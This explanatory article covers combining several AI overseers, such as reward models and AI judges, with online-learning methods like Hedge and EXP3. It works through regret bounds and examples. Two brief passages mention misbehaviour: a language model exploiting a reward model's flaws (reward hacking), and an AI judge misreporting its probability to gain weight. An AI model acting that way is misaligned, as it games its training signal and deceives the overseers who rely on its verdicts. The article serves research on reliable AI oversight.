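# Weighting Several AI Overseers: When Hedge Applies and When the Problem Is a Bandit

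## What does it mean to weight several overseers, and what does the learner see?

Developers of AI systems often have several evaluators for the same system and do not know in advance which to trust. Online learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with successive decisions, provides methods for learning this as the decisions are made. The learner starts by giving each evaluator some weight, compares past verdicts with correct answers where it has them, and shifts weight towards the evaluators that did well. Some methods, such as Hedge, require every evaluator's result after each decision, while bandit methods require only the result of the evaluator whose advice the learner followed.

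An overseer is any evaluator, whether a reward model, an AI judge, a classifier or a person. A verdict is what an overseer returns about one item: a score, an approval or rejection, or a preference between two answers.

### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model takes a text and returns a single number for its quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models are usually trained. People or automated checks compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model so that the gap between its two scores predicts the preferred answer. If the scores are r1 and r2, the predicted probability that the first answer wins is exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)), so a one-point lead gives a probability of about 73%. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score higher, or use the scores to pick the best of several answers.

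An AI judge needs no such training. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes it as a capable language model with judging instructions in its prompt. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) notes that AI judges have spread because human evaluation, though high in quality, is expensive and hard to scale, but adds that their reliability can't be taken for granted.

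An overseer's quality also varies with the task. In the benchmark that Malik and colleagues built, an overseer mostly picks the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% at spotting answers that stay on topic, against 80.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. On mathematics, Gemini scored 89.8% and the reward model 77.6%. A third system, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, beat both on factual accuracy.

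Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same instability among 21 AI judges tested in March and April 2026. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are expert preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness. Ranks exaggerate the instability somewhat, because all 21 judges fall within 13.5 points of each other on MT-Bench, measured by agreement corrected for chance, and a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, though, the spread is 60.4 points, so a low rank there means a much worse judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three of the study's benchmarks, so a single overseer may sometimes be enough, but it is difficult to know which one to use for one's own items before the labels are available.

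*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad et al., 2024) gives two more reasons not to settle on one reward model. Public rankings rely on human preference labels, some of which are wrong or ambiguous. And a language model trained hard against one reward model may learn to exploit that reward model's flaws, known as reward hacking. But using several reward models takes more memory and computing time, and their scores can conflict.

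### One round

Online learning divides the work into T rounds. The learner is the procedure that keeps a weight for each of the K overseers, and each round runs as follows.

1. An item arrives, for instance an answer that a chatbot has drafted.
2. The learner obtains verdicts on the item from some or all of the overseers.
3. Using the verdicts and the current weights, the learner takes a decision, such as releasing the answer or blocking it.
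4. A reference label may appear, meaning the answer that counts as correct. Usually somebody has to pay for it by having the item checked, which is an audit. Sometimes there is only a consequence, such as a complaint from a user.
5. The learner changes the weights.

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, describe nearly this protocol, except that every member of their pool predicts in every round and a label always arrives at the end. With AI overseers, predictions and labels both cost money, which is why the protocol has "some" in step 2 and "may" in step 4.

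The running example is a company that screens chatbot answers with a panel of K = 8 overseers over T = 10,000 rounds, one answer per round. Losses are between 0 and 1.

### Selecting, voting and routing

The same weights can lead to different decisions, depending on whether the learner selects one overseer or takes a vote. Suppose three overseers have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the first approves an answer while the other two reject it. A learner that follows the heaviest overseer approves the answer, and one that draws an overseer at random in proportion to weight approves it with probability 0.45. A learner that takes a vote adds up the weights on each side and rejects the answer, because the weights for rejection total 0.55. When the verdicts are scores, the vote becomes a weighted average. Littlestone and Warmuth analysed both uses. Their main algorithm takes a weighted vote,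 and one can read their randomized version as drawing a single member of the pool.

Routing lets the weights depend on the item, with one set for mathematics, say, and another for stories, and it can be combined with either selecting or voting. Nguyen and colleagues combine it with selecting, using a bandit algorithm that receives a numerical summary of each batch of prompts and picks one reward model for that batch. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) combines routing with averaging. Its system predicts how reliable each judge will be on the item, keeps the judges with the highest predictions, and averages their scores, weighted by those predictions. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, gives every judge a separate weight for each dimension of quality, such as coherence or relevance, because the most reliable judge on one dimension can be among the least reliable on another.

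Whether voting helps depends on how much the judges' errors overlap. Eight judges that fail on the same items are little better than one. Besides the best single judge and the plain average, *JudgeMoE* (2026) therefore includes a pool with fixed weights that gives less influence to judges whose errors are large or highly correlated.

### Loss and regret

A loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how badly an overseer or a decision did in a round. For approvals and rejections, the loss is 0 for a match with the reference label and 1 for a mismatch. For scores, a verdict of 0.7 when the label is 1.0 might have a loss of 0.3.

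Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single overseer in hindsight. For a learner that selects, Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook, defines it in a form equivalent to

R(T) = Σₜ ℓ(t, aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓ(t, a)

where ℓ(t, a) is the loss of overseer a in round t, and aₜ is the overseer that the learner followed in that round. Here is a made-up case with three overseers and five rounds.

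| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Learner follows | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 | | 3 |

The learner lost 3 and the best overseer, B, lost 1, so the regret is 3 − 1 = 2. Regret compares the learner with the best single overseer kept throughout, not with the best choice in each round. Choosing the best overseer in each round would have lost nothing here, since two of the three were right every time.

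For the same reason, regret can be negative. A plain majority vote would have made no mistakes in this table, for a regret of −1. Routing could also have had zero loss if round 3 was an essay and the other rounds were mathematics and code, by sending essays to A and everything else to B. With five rounds, though, someone looking back can nearly always find such a pattern.

Choosing the benchmark in hindsight also makes it depend partly on luck. Suppose all eight overseers in the running example gave their verdicts by independent coin flips. Each would make 5,000 errors on average over 10,000 rounds, and so would any learner. But the luckiest of the eight would make about 71 fewer on average, and those 71 would count as regret. When losses are random, Seldin therefore uses pseudo-regret, which compares the learner's expected loss with the lowest expected loss of any overseer and is zero in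 this example.

More important for oversight, regret is relative to the panel's best member. If that member errs on 30% of the 10,000 items, a learner with a regret of 100 makes 3,100 errors. If it errs on only 5%, a learner with a regret of 400 makes 900. Real panels can be as poor as the first. On JudgeBench, five of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 3 8B) matched the labels on between 64% and 68% of items, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96%. A learner with no regret against those five would still be wrong about a third of the time. Littlestone and Warmuth stated that their relative results are useful only if the pool contains at least one member that can handle the input without many mistakes.

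### What the learner sees

Under full information, the learner sees every overseer's loss after each round. In the table, it follows A in round 1, loses 1, and then learns that it would have lost 0 by following B or C. By the end, it has seen all fifteen losses. Counterfactual feedback is information about what the learner would have lost by following a different overseer.

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. In the same five rounds, it would see one error in one trial for A, one in one for C, and one in three for B. A looks hopeless, although it was right in rounds 2, 3 and 5. To discover that A is better than it looks, the learner would have to try it again and risk another mistake. This is known as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Seldin's standard examples of the two kinds of feedback are investment and medical treatment. An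 investor can look up the next day's price of every stock, including those not bought, but a doctor never observes how the same patient would have fared on another drug.

How a learner decides does not by itself determine what it sees. A learner can follow a single overseer and still have full information if it also collects the other verdicts and a reference label. A learner that takes a vote of all eight overseers already has their verdicts, so one label gives it all eight losses.

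Computing a loss takes a verdict and a reference label, and either can be missing. Verdicts cost computation (or wages, where the overseer is a person), and labels cost audits. Write p for the share of rounds that somebody audits. In the running example the two economies combine like this:

| Overseers run in each round | Share audited (p) | Verdicts | Reference labels | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
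| All 8 | 100% | 80,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| All 8 | 10% | 80,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The top row is full information. In the second row, the learner has every verdict but does not observe even its own loss in nine rounds out of ten. In the audited rounds it sees every overseer's loss, so this is not a bandit problem, although people sometimes call it one because feedback is scarce. The third row is bandit feedback, though this may be only by choice if the learner could still run the other seven overseers on the same item.

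Two works on this subject address the shortage of labels. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (2025) keeps the expert-advice protocol when the label budget is extremely small, on the grounds that a learner can find a good mixture of existing experts from very few samples. Ahn uses no labels and estimates each judge's reliability from the ratings alone. This assumes that the judges' ratings are independent of one another given an item's true quality. Judges with a shared bias would violate that assumption, and their agreement could then be mistaken for reliability.

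### Where the methods come from

The bandit problem is the older of the two. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered experiments in which the results so far determine what to sample next. Statistical theory at the time mostly fixed the sample in advance. The National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Robbins lists this among the research areas he created. The problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler facing several machines learns about each only by playing it. For decades, nearly all solutions relied on statistical assumptions about the machines. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1995) posed the adversarial version in *Gambling in a rigged casino*, and their journal paper, *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), makes no such assumptions about the payoffs. EXP3, the standard bandit method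 for adversarial losses, comes from this work.

The full-information methods grew out of the study of prediction. In work first published in 1989, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that if the best of K predictors makes m mistakes, their weighted vote makes at most a constant times (log K + m) mistakes, whatever the sequence of items. Vladimir Vovk found the best possible constants for guarantees of this form. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the weighted-majority rule from right-or-wrong predictions to any losses between 0 and 1, and named the algorithm Hedge. They introduced the problem with the example of a gambler on horse races who divides each stake among his friends according to how well they have been doing.

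## How does Hedge set the weights when every overseer is scored?

When all eight overseers return a verdict on every answer and every answer gets a reference label, the learner can score every overseer in every round. Hedge turns these scores into weights with one multiplication per overseer. Seldin's version runs as follows.

1. Give every overseer a weight of 1 and choose a learning rate η greater than 0.
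2. At the start of round t, divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The results are probabilities. Draw one overseer with these probabilities and follow its verdict.
3. When the losses ℓ(t, a) arrive, multiply the weight of each overseer a by exp(−η × ℓ(t, a)). Then go back to step 2.

Freund and Schapire wrote the factor as β to the power of the loss, which is the same rule with β = exp(−η). After any number of rounds, an overseer's weight is exp(−η × its total loss so far), so an early error counts as much as a late one.

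Here is a made-up run with three overseers, four rounds and η = 0.5. An error of one point multiplies an overseer's weight by exp(−0.5) = 0.607. In round 4, overseer C's score is off by half a point, which multiplies its weight by exp(−0.25) = 0.779.

| Round | Probabilities of A, B, C | Losses of A, B, C | Hedge's expected loss | Weights afterwards | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.607, 1, 1 | 2.607 |
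| 2 | 0.233, 0.384, 0.384 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.616 | 0.368, 1, 0.607 | 1.974 |
| 3 | 0.186, 0.506, 0.307 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.506 | 0.368, 0.607, 0.607 | 1.581 |
| 4 | 0.233, 0.384, 0.384 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.223, 0.607, 0.472 | 1.302 |

Hedge's expected loss in a round is the average of the three overseers' losses, weighted by their probabilities. Summed over the rounds, it is 1.88. B, the best overseer, lost 1 in total, so the regret is 0.88. The expected loss was high in round 3 because B made its only error then, while it held more than half of the weight. The probabilities before round 4 are the same as before round 2 because they depend only on the differences between the overseers' total losses, and both times A had one more error than each of the others.

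The learning rate, η, controls how fast the weights move. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on combining economic forecasts, describes the two extremes. With η = 0 there is no learning, and with a very large η the learner follows whichever overseer is currently ahead. Following the leader can fail badly. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, tried it on a sequence in which two overseers take turns at being wrong. The first round puts one of them half a point ahead, and from round 2 to round 79 the current leader is wrong every time. A learner that follows the leader therefore makes 78 errors in a row, although each overseer errs in only 39 of those rounds. Over the same rounds, Hedge with η = 0.5 would never put more than about 56% of the weight on the leader, and would lose about 44 points.

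### The regret bound, line by line

The proof is based on the sum of the weights. Let W(t) be this sum after t rounds, so W(0) = K, and let p(t, a) be the probability of overseer a in round t. Let h(t) be Hedge's expected loss in round t, H its total over all T rounds, and L* the total loss of the best overseer.

In each round, every weight shrinks by its own factor, so the sum shrinks by the weighted average of those factors:

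W(t) / W(t−1) = Σₐ p(t, a) exp(−η ℓ(t, a))

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, puts a ceiling on such an average when the losses are between 0 and 1:

Σₐ p(t, a) exp(−η ℓ(t, a)) ≤ exp(−η h(t) + η²/8)

The 1/8 is half of 1/4, the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have. Multiplying these inequalities together for all T rounds gives

W(T) ≤ K exp(−η H + η² T/8)

The sum is also at least as large as any one of its terms, including the weight of the best overseer:

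W(T) ≥ exp(−η L*)

Combining the last two lines and taking logarithms gives

−η L* ≤ ln K − η H + η² T/8

and after rearranging and dividing by η,

H − L* ≤ ln K / η + η T/8

The left side is the expected regret. In the hand-worked run, the final sum of 1.302 falls between the floor of 0.607 and the ceiling of 1.327.

One can read the first term as the price of starting out ignorant and the second as the price of overreacting to single rounds. A larger η reduces the first and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln K / T), and the bound is then

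H − L* ≤ √(T ln K / 2)

For K = 8 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 102, or 0.010 a round. If the best overseer errs on 5% of the answers, Hedge errs on at most about 6% in expectation. The learning rate η is 0.041, so each error reduces an overseer's weight by 4%, and an overseer with 17 more errors than another has half the other's weight. η does not have to be set very precisely. Doubling or halving it raises the bound from 102 to 127, though a value ten times too large or too small raises it to 515.

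Older versions of the bound are looser. When nothing is known about the best overseer's loss, Freund and Schapire's bound is √(2T ln K) + ln K, which is 206 in the running example. Seldin proves √(2T ln K) in the main text and leaves the tighter version as an exercise.

The proof assumes only that the losses are between 0 and 1. Freund and Schapire even let an adversary choose each round's losses after seeing the learner's current probabilities. But the bound of 102 applies only in expectation. If the losses don't depend on the random draws, the number of errors over the 10,000 rounds varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of at most 50, and much less once most of the weight is on one overseer.

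Hedge's guarantee requires the random draw. Suppose two overseers always disagree and the learner decides by a fixed rule, such as the weighted majority. An opponent who knows the rule can make the reference label the opposite of the learner's decision every time. The learner then makes 10,000 errors, while the better overseer makes at most 5,000. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, prove that a deterministic weighted vote makes at most 2(1 + η)m + 2 ln K / η errors when the best overseer makes m, and that no deterministic method can avoid the factor of 2. With m = 500, the best choice of η gives a bound of about 1,130 errors, against 602 for Hedge. These bounds cover the worst case, and a weighted vote may still do better than any single overseer on an ordinary panel whose errors overlap little. To use the whole panel and keep the better guarantee,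 the learner can approve an answer with a probability equal to the weighted share of approvals. When the only choices are to approve or reject, this is equivalent to drawing one overseer.

### Why a larger panel costs so little

Every overseer starts with 1/K of the weight, and the best one's share has to grow to nearly all of it. Hedge updates the weights by multiplication, so the lead in errors this requires is proportional to ln K. Going from 8 overseers to 80 raises the regret bound from 102 to 148, and a panel of 8,000 would have a bound of 212. The extra verdicts cost money but add little regret, because one reference label scores every overseer. EXP3 receives only one overseer's loss per round, so extra overseers add more to its regret.

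Freund and Schapire's analysis allows unequal starting weights, provided they add up to 1. For an overseer that starts with weight w, ln K then becomes ln(1/w). Suppose the company has tested one of its eight overseers beforehand and gives it half of the starting weight, with the rest shared equally among the other seven. With η still at 0.041, the regret is at most 68 relative to the tested overseer and 116 relative to any of the others. The analysis also covers groups of overseers. If all eight start with equal weights and four of them do about equally well, those four hold half of the starting weight, so ln 8 falls to ln 2 when the comparison is with the worst of the four.

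### Fair coins and the lower bound

No method can have a worst-case regret much lower than √(T ln K / 2). With the coin-flipping overseers from the previous section, any learner has an expected loss of T/2, while the luckiest of the K overseers does better on average by an amount that approaches √(T ln K / 2) as T and K grow. That difference is the learner's average regret over all possible sequences of flips, so at least one sequence must cause at least that much regret. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) proved this and gave an algorithm whose regret has the same leading constant.

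With only eight overseers, the luckiest leads by about 71 errors, so the best achievable worst-case regret is somewhere between 71 and 102. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also describe the exactly optimal strategy for yes-or-no outcomes, but the computation they give grows exponentially with the number of overseers.

A similar bound holds when one overseer really is better than the others. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that if the best overseer's expected loss is lower than everyone else's by at least a gap Δ, every learner has a pseudo-regret of at least ln K / (256Δ) on some panel with that gap, provided that Δ is below 1/4 and the run is long enough. The difficult gaps are around √(ln K / T), which is 0.014 in the running example. A lead of 1.4 percentage points is hard to detect within 10,000 answers but large enough to matter over the whole run.

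### When the best overseer makes few errors

If the best overseer rarely errs, the learner can afford a higher learning rate, and the bound depends on L* instead of T. Freund and Schapire's bound is √(2 L* ln K) + ln K, where L* may be any upper limit on the best overseer's loss that the learner knows in advance. For approvals and rejections, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improve this to √(L* ln K) + ½ log₂ K. Their algorithm approves an answer with a probability that depends somewhat more steeply on the weighted share of approvals than under Hedge. With K = 8, the regret bounds are:

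| Errors of the best overseer | Freund and Schapire | Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 15.9 |
| 500 | 47.7 | 33.7 |
| 3,000 | 113.8 | 80.5 |

Freund and Schapire's bound is worse than the ordinary bound of 102 if the panel's best overseer errs on 30% of 10,000 answers, but it is less than half of 102 if that overseer errs on 5%.

A company is unlikely to know L* in advance, since if it knew how often its best overseer errs, it would probably also know which overseer that was. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues avoid the need to know L* by guessing an upper limit on it, running the algorithm until its loss shows that the guess was too low, and restarting with a higher guess. For seven or more overseers, the regret is then at most 4√(L* ln K) + 2.8 ln K. In the running example, this bound is below 102 only if the best overseer makes fewer than about 280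 errors.

### When losses are random and one overseer is clearly best

The other favourable case is a stream of similar items, in which each round's losses are drawn independently from the same distribution and one overseer's expected loss is at least Δ below every other's. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that Hedge then has a pseudo-regret of at most (4 ln K + 25)/Δ, however long the run. This requires a learning rate that falls over time, η = 2√(ln K / t) in round t. Their proof splits the run into two parts. In the first, which lasts for a number of rounds of order ln K / Δ², random variation can obscure which overseer is best, but the worst-case bound limits the regret to order ln K / Δ. After that, the best overseer is very probably ahead by a margin that grows with t, and the combined weight of the others falls so fast that the extra loss they add over all the remaining rounds is finite.

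A fixed η does not have this property. Consider an easy panel, with one overseer that is always right and seven that are always wrong. If η is fixed at 0.041, the best value for 10,000 rounds in the worst case, Hedge has an expected loss of about 51 before the seven bad overseers have lost their weight. With the falling rate, the expected loss is about 1.7. Mourtada and Gaïffas found the same pattern in simulations with ten overseers whose error rates ranged from 30% to 50%. Regret levelled off at a small value with the falling rate and was of order √T with the fixed one.

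The constant of 25 makes the guarantee weak for short runs. With K = 8 and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 333, which is higher than the worst-case bound at T = 10,000. The guarantee is more useful when the gap is large. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 28 points ahead of the best of the five weaker judges named earlier. For a panel of those six, the bound is about 115 errors over any number of similar items, while the worst-case bound for the same algorithm is 134 at 10,000 items and 1,339 at a million.

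A falling rate is also useful when T is unknown, because its worst-case bound of √(T ln K) holds at every point in the run. At 10,000 rounds this bound is 144, which is 42 more than the bound for the best fixed rate. The older remedy, the doubling trick, restarts Hedge with a new fixed rate whenever the number of rounds reaches a power of two. Seldin's bound for it is 348. Mourtada and Gaïffas recommend the falling rate even when the learner knows T. This seems right for a panel of AI judges, which is more likely to face a stream of similar items than the worst case.

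### Setting the learning rate from the losses

The falling rate does poorly when the best overseers are near-copies of each other, which is likely if several judges use related models. Suppose judge A errs on 5% of answers, and judge B errs on the same answers and on another 1%. Every time they disagree, A is right, so a handful of disagreements should be enough to show that A is better. But the falling rate depends only on t and K. With K = 8, it takes about 25,000 rounds to reduce B's weight to 1% of A's, by which time A has been right in all of about 250 disagreements. The harm here is modest, about 20 extra errors over an unlimited run. But Mourtada and Gaïffas construct examples of this kind in which the regret is of order √(T ln K), while methods that adapt to the losses keep it to order ln K.

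AdaHedge, which de Rooij and colleagues described in 2014, is one such method. The proof above assumes that Hedge's expected loss can exceed −(1/η) ln(W(t)/W(t−1)) by up to η/8 in every round. The actual excess is often much smaller, and it is zero when all the overseers have the same loss. AdaHedge adds up the actual excesses and sets η to ln K divided by the total so far. If the overseers seldom disagree, the total grows slowly, so η stays high and each disagreement changes the weights more. In simulations by Mourtada and Gaïffas, AdaHedge did about as well as the falling rate on the panel with error rates of 30% to 50%, and better on a panel whose best member had an average loss of 0.04.

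NormalHedge, by Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu (2009), has no learning rate. It gives each overseer a weight based on R, the learner's total loss minus the overseer's. An overseer with a negative R has done worse than the learner and gets no weight. The others get a weight proportional to R × exp(R²/(2c)). The learner recomputes c in every round so that the average of exp(R²/(2c)) over the whole panel, counting a negative R as zero, equals e. An overseer that has lost its weight can regain it if the learner's total loss later exceeds its own.

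### Averaging probabilities

Every bound so far that grows with T applies to a learner that follows one overseer or makes a yes-or-no decision. If the overseers report probabilities and the learner can too, the bound need not grow with T.

Suppose each overseer reports a probability q that an answer is acceptable, the label y is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and the loss is the squared error (q − y)². Two overseers with equal weights report 0.9 and 0.3, and the answer turns out to be acceptable. Their losses are 0.01 and 0.49, so a learner that picks one of them at random loses 0.25 on average. A learner that reports their average, 0.6, loses only 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the two reports. With squared error, the loss of the average report always equals the average loss minus the variance of the reports, so averaging has a lower expected loss than picking at random whenever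 the overseers disagree.

This gain is large enough to cancel the η²/8 in the proof. When η = 1/2, the function exp(−η(q − y)²) is concave for all q between 0 and 1, so its value at the weighted average of the reports is at least the weighted average of its values. Writing q̄ for the average report, this means

exp(−η(q̄ − y)²) ≥ Σₐ p(t, a) exp(−η ℓ(t, a)) = W(t) / W(t−1)

Taking logarithms, the learner's loss in round t is at most (1/η) × [ln W(t−1) − ln W(t)]. Over T rounds, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

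total loss ≤ (1/η) × [ln K − ln W(T)] ≤ L* + ln K / η = L* + 2 ln K

For K = 8, the regret is at most 4.2, however many rounds the run has. The learning rate is about 12 times the 0.041 above, so the weights settle much sooner.

Losses with this concavity are called exp-concave, and *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses the same property to analyse how one model can learn from another's noisy feedback. Logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is exp-concave with η = 1. The bound is then ln K, or 2.1, and the weight update is Bayes' rule. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) describes a weaker condition due to Vovk, called mixability, which requires only that some combined prediction, not necessarily the weighted average, satisfy the inequality. Squared error is mixable with η = 2, so a learner that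 combines the reports with Vovk's more complicated formula can reduce the bound to ½ ln K, about 1.0.

None of this works for the 0-1 loss on approvals and rejections, because a company must either release an answer or block it. If it releases the answer with probability 0.6, its expected loss is exactly the weighted average of the overseers' losses, with nothing subtracted for their disagreement. The coin-flip argument then applies, and the worst-case regret grows with √T. The absolute error |q − y| has the same problem because it is linear in q for either label.

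Reward models that compare two answers fit the squared-error setting well, because their scores for the two answers can be converted into a probability that the first is preferred. An AI judge can state a probability if the prompt asks for one, but it might misreport that probability to increase its weight.

The 4.2 and the 102 are in different units, though, and a small regret in squared error does not guarantee few wrong decisions. Suppose the company approves an answer whenever the averaged probability is above one half. Every wrong decision has a squared error of at least 1/4, so the number of wrong decisions is at most four times the total squared error. If the best overseer has an average squared error of 0.05, this allows up to 2,017 wrong decisions in 10,000. The real number would probably be far lower. Still, a company that cares only about wrong releases and wrong blocks gets a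 firmer guarantee from Hedge with the 0-1 loss. Averaging is better when the company uses the probability itself, for instance as a training signal or to rank answers for human review.

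## How much is lost when only the chosen overseer is scored?

A company that runs only the overseer whose verdict it follows avoids running the other seven in each round, but it can then use each reference label to score only one overseer instead of eight. EXP3, the standard method for this situation, is Hedge with estimated losses in place of the true ones. Its regret bound in the running example is 577, compared with 102 for Hedge. Some of the difference comes from a looser proof, and the rest comes from the missing losses.

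### Filling in the missing losses

EXP3 assigns a loss of zero to each overseer that the learner did not follow. For the one it did follow, EXP3 uses the observed loss divided by the probability with which the learner chose that overseer. This correction is called importance weighting. The rest of the algorithm is the same as Hedge. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) gives an update in which a learner that chose an overseer with probability p and observed a loss of ℓ multiplies that overseer's weight by exp(−η × ℓ/p) and leaves the other weights unchanged.

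The original version by Auer and colleagues used rewards and chose an overseer completely at random in a small share of rounds. Seldin explains that the version with losses does not need those random choices. Following an overseer can only lower its weight, so the learner never gets stuck on one that keeps making errors.

An example with two overseers shows why the division is right. Suppose the learner follows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and A's true loss this round is 0.4 and B's is 0.6.

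| Learner follows | Probability | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The averages equal the true losses, even though the learner sees only one of the two losses each round. But each estimate of B's loss is either 0 or 3, and neither is close to the true value of 0.6. The variance of an estimate is ℓ²(1/p − 1), so estimates get noisier as the learner follows an overseer less often. The variance is 0.04 for A and 1.44 for B. If B's probability were 0.02, its estimate would be 30 in one round out of fifty and 0 in the others, with a variance of 17.6.

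### The regret bound for EXP3

The proof in Seldin's textbook begins like the one for Hedge. Write ℓ̂(t, a) for the estimated loss of overseer a in round t. In each round, the sum of the weights shrinks by

W(t) / W(t−1) = Σₐ p(t, a) exp(−η ℓ̂(t, a))

Hoeffding's lemma does not help here, because the estimates can be far above 1. A cruder inequality, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, takes its place and leads to

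Σₐ p(t, a) exp(−η ℓ̂(t, a)) ≤ exp(−η Σₐ p(t, a) ℓ̂(t, a) + (η²/2) Σₐ p(t, a) ℓ̂(t, a)²)

With b as the best overseer, the same steps as for Hedge then give

Σₜ Σₐ p(t, a) ℓ̂(t, a) − Σₜ ℓ̂(t, b) ≤ ln K / η + (η/2) Σₜ Σₐ p(t, a) ℓ̂(t, a)²

Now average both sides over the learner's random draws. Because the estimates are right on average, the first sum becomes the learner's expected loss and the second becomes L*, the true loss of the best overseer. In the last sum, ℓ̂(t, a)² has an average of at most 1/p(t, a). The factor p(t, a) in front cancels this, so each overseer adds at most 1 and each round at most K:

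expected regret ≤ ln K / η + η K T / 2

The right side is smallest at η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), where the bound is √(2 T K ln K). In the running example, η is 0.0072 and the bound is 577.

The method works only because of this cancellation. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) notes that the estimates can be very large, but an overseer's estimates are very large only when its probability is very small, and the sum weights them by that probability. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states that the bound holds for any sequence of losses fixed in advance, so the losses can be arbitrary but cannot depend on the learner's choices.

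The second term of the bound was ηT/8 for Hedge. For EXP3 it is 4K times as large, or 32 times with eight overseers, which makes the final bound √32, or about 5.7, times as large. The factor of K comes from the variance of the estimates, and the 4 arises because the proof can't use Hoeffding's lemma. Seldin's simpler proof for Hedge, which doesn't use the lemma either, gives a bound of 204, and EXP3's bound is √8, or about 2.8, times that.

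### How many more rounds

Dividing each bound by T gives the average regret per round. To bring it down to a target ε, the bounds require ln K / (2ε²) rounds with full information and 2K ln K / ε² rounds with bandit feedback, if the learner tunes η for that number of rounds. With K = 8:

| Target for average regret | Rounds, full information | Rounds, bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 104 | 3,327 |
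| 0.05 | 416 | 13,308 |
| 0.02 | 2,599 | 83,178 |
| 0.01 | 10,397 | 332,711 |

With bandit feedback, the company's 10,000 rounds are not quite enough to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.05, or five more errors per hundred answers than the best overseer makes. Full information gives the same guarantee after 416 rounds.

These figures are upper bounds, not measurements, so either method may need far fewer rounds on an actual panel. Part of the ratio of 32 arises only because one proof is looser than the other. The effect of panel size is more robust. For a target of 0.05, going from 8 overseers to 80 raises the bound from 416 rounds to 876 with full information, and from 13,308 to about 280,000 with bandit feedback.

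### Could a better method close the gap?

No algorithm can remove the dependence on K. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) proves that every bandit method has a regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some panel. The hard case is a panel with one overseer slightly better than the other K − 1, which are identical.

Suppose seven overseers err on half of the answers, and the eighth has an error rate lower by a small amount ε. Telling the two error rates apart takes about 1/ε² trials. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that chooses the overseers equally often gets 1,250 trials of each, so the smallest difference it can detect is about ε = √(1/1,250), or 0.028. Until it finds the better overseer, it loses about 0.028 in most rounds, for a total on the order of εT = √(KT), or 283. A learner with full information gets 10,000 trials of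 every overseer in the same time.

The proved constant is much smaller than this rough argument suggests. In the running example, √(KT)/20 is only 14. A lemma in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof gives about 54 with K = 8 and the best ε, but that is still less than the 71 that the coin-flip argument gives for any learner, with or without full information. So for eight overseers, these results don't prove that bandit feedback must increase regret. For 80 overseers, the same lemma gives 218, while Hedge's upper bound is 148, so no bandit method could match Hedge on a panel of that size. The difference grows with √K.

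The upper bound for EXP3 still has a factor of √(ln K) that the lower bound lacks. Audibert and Bubeck removed it in 2009 with a family of methods called INF, short for Implicitly Normalized Forecaster. EXP3 makes an overseer's probability fall exponentially with its estimated total loss, but INF can use a power of that loss instead. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, analyse one such rule, in which the probability of overseer a is

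4 / (η (L̂(a) − x))²

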